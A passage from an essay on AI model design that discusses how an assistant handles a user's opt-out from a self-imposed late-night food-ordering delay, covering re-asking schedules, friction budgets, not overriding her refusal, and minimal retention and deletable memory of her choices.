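The compromise still protects her only weakly from herself, because she can skip the wait every night. She could ask the assistant to remove the skip button. But she might misjudge what she can stick to, as savers in John's study did when they chose their own penalties, so a one-week trial would be wiser than an open-ended arrangement.

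### After she opts out

What the assistant may do next depends on which exit Dana took.

| Exit | When it takes effect | When the assistant may raise the subject again |
|---|---|---|
| Skips once | Immediately | At her next late order |
| Switches it off for takeaway | Immediately, or the next day if she agreed to that | Once, on a date she chooses |
| Switches it off for good | Immediately | Only if she brings it up |

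After a user skips the wait, the assistant should place the food order and not mention it again. A remark at breakfast about last night's noodles would make the user more reluctant to skip the wait next time.

If Dana has switched the friction off for one habit, it is less clear whether the assistant should ask about it again. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) studied people who could choose how difficult to make the interventions in their behaviour-change software. They chose weaker settings over time but expected to return to stronger ones soon. Dana, too, may only want a rest from the delay, which is a reason to ask again. But the users' drift towards weaker settings is also a reason not to take "later" too literally. If the assistant treated every "not now" as permission to ask again next week, it would end up nagging her, apparently with her consent. When she switches the delay off, it should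 instead ask whether she would like it to check back, and when. If she names a date, it should ask once on that date and, if she puts it off again, leave her to raise the subject. If she doesn't name a date, it shouldn't ask again.

*Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026), a framework for governing how people and AI agents interact, proposes a "friction budget" that limits how much resistance an agent can add, so that it doesn't interfere with the user's task. Such a budget could also count repeat offers, because an assistant that helped Dana with six habits could keep to a sensible schedule for each one and still bother her almost every day.

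The assistant must not simply replace one kind of friction with another. If Dana switches off the open delay and the assistant starts putting a recipe at the top of the list, she has not really opted out. It could offer her the reminder instead, but only once, while she is switching off the delay.

If the danger were much greater, there might be a case for overriding Dana's refusal. Sunstein thinks nudgers should be open to mandates and bans where the evidence is very strong, and gives trans fats and seat belts as examples. But such mandates come from a government that voters can remove, and Dana's provider has no such authority over her supper.

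The assistant has to record her refusal, or it would ask her again the following night, but it needs only the setting and the date. With a full history of what she skipped and when, it could also work out which wording makes her give up, or conclude that she has little willpower and show her more restaurant offers. The assistant has no good reason to keep that history unless she asks for something that requires it, such as a monthly count of her late orders.

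Dana's old resolution may also stay in the assistant's memory and influence its suggestions long after she has switched the delay off. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) examines whether users can revise a direction they gave an assistant earlier, and argues that having the final choice over its output does not by itself give them control over what it does. Dana should therefore be able to see and delete both the resolution and the record of her refusals. If she deletes the resolution, the assistant no longer has a goal of hers to cite, and it should order noodles when she asks for them at 11 pm.
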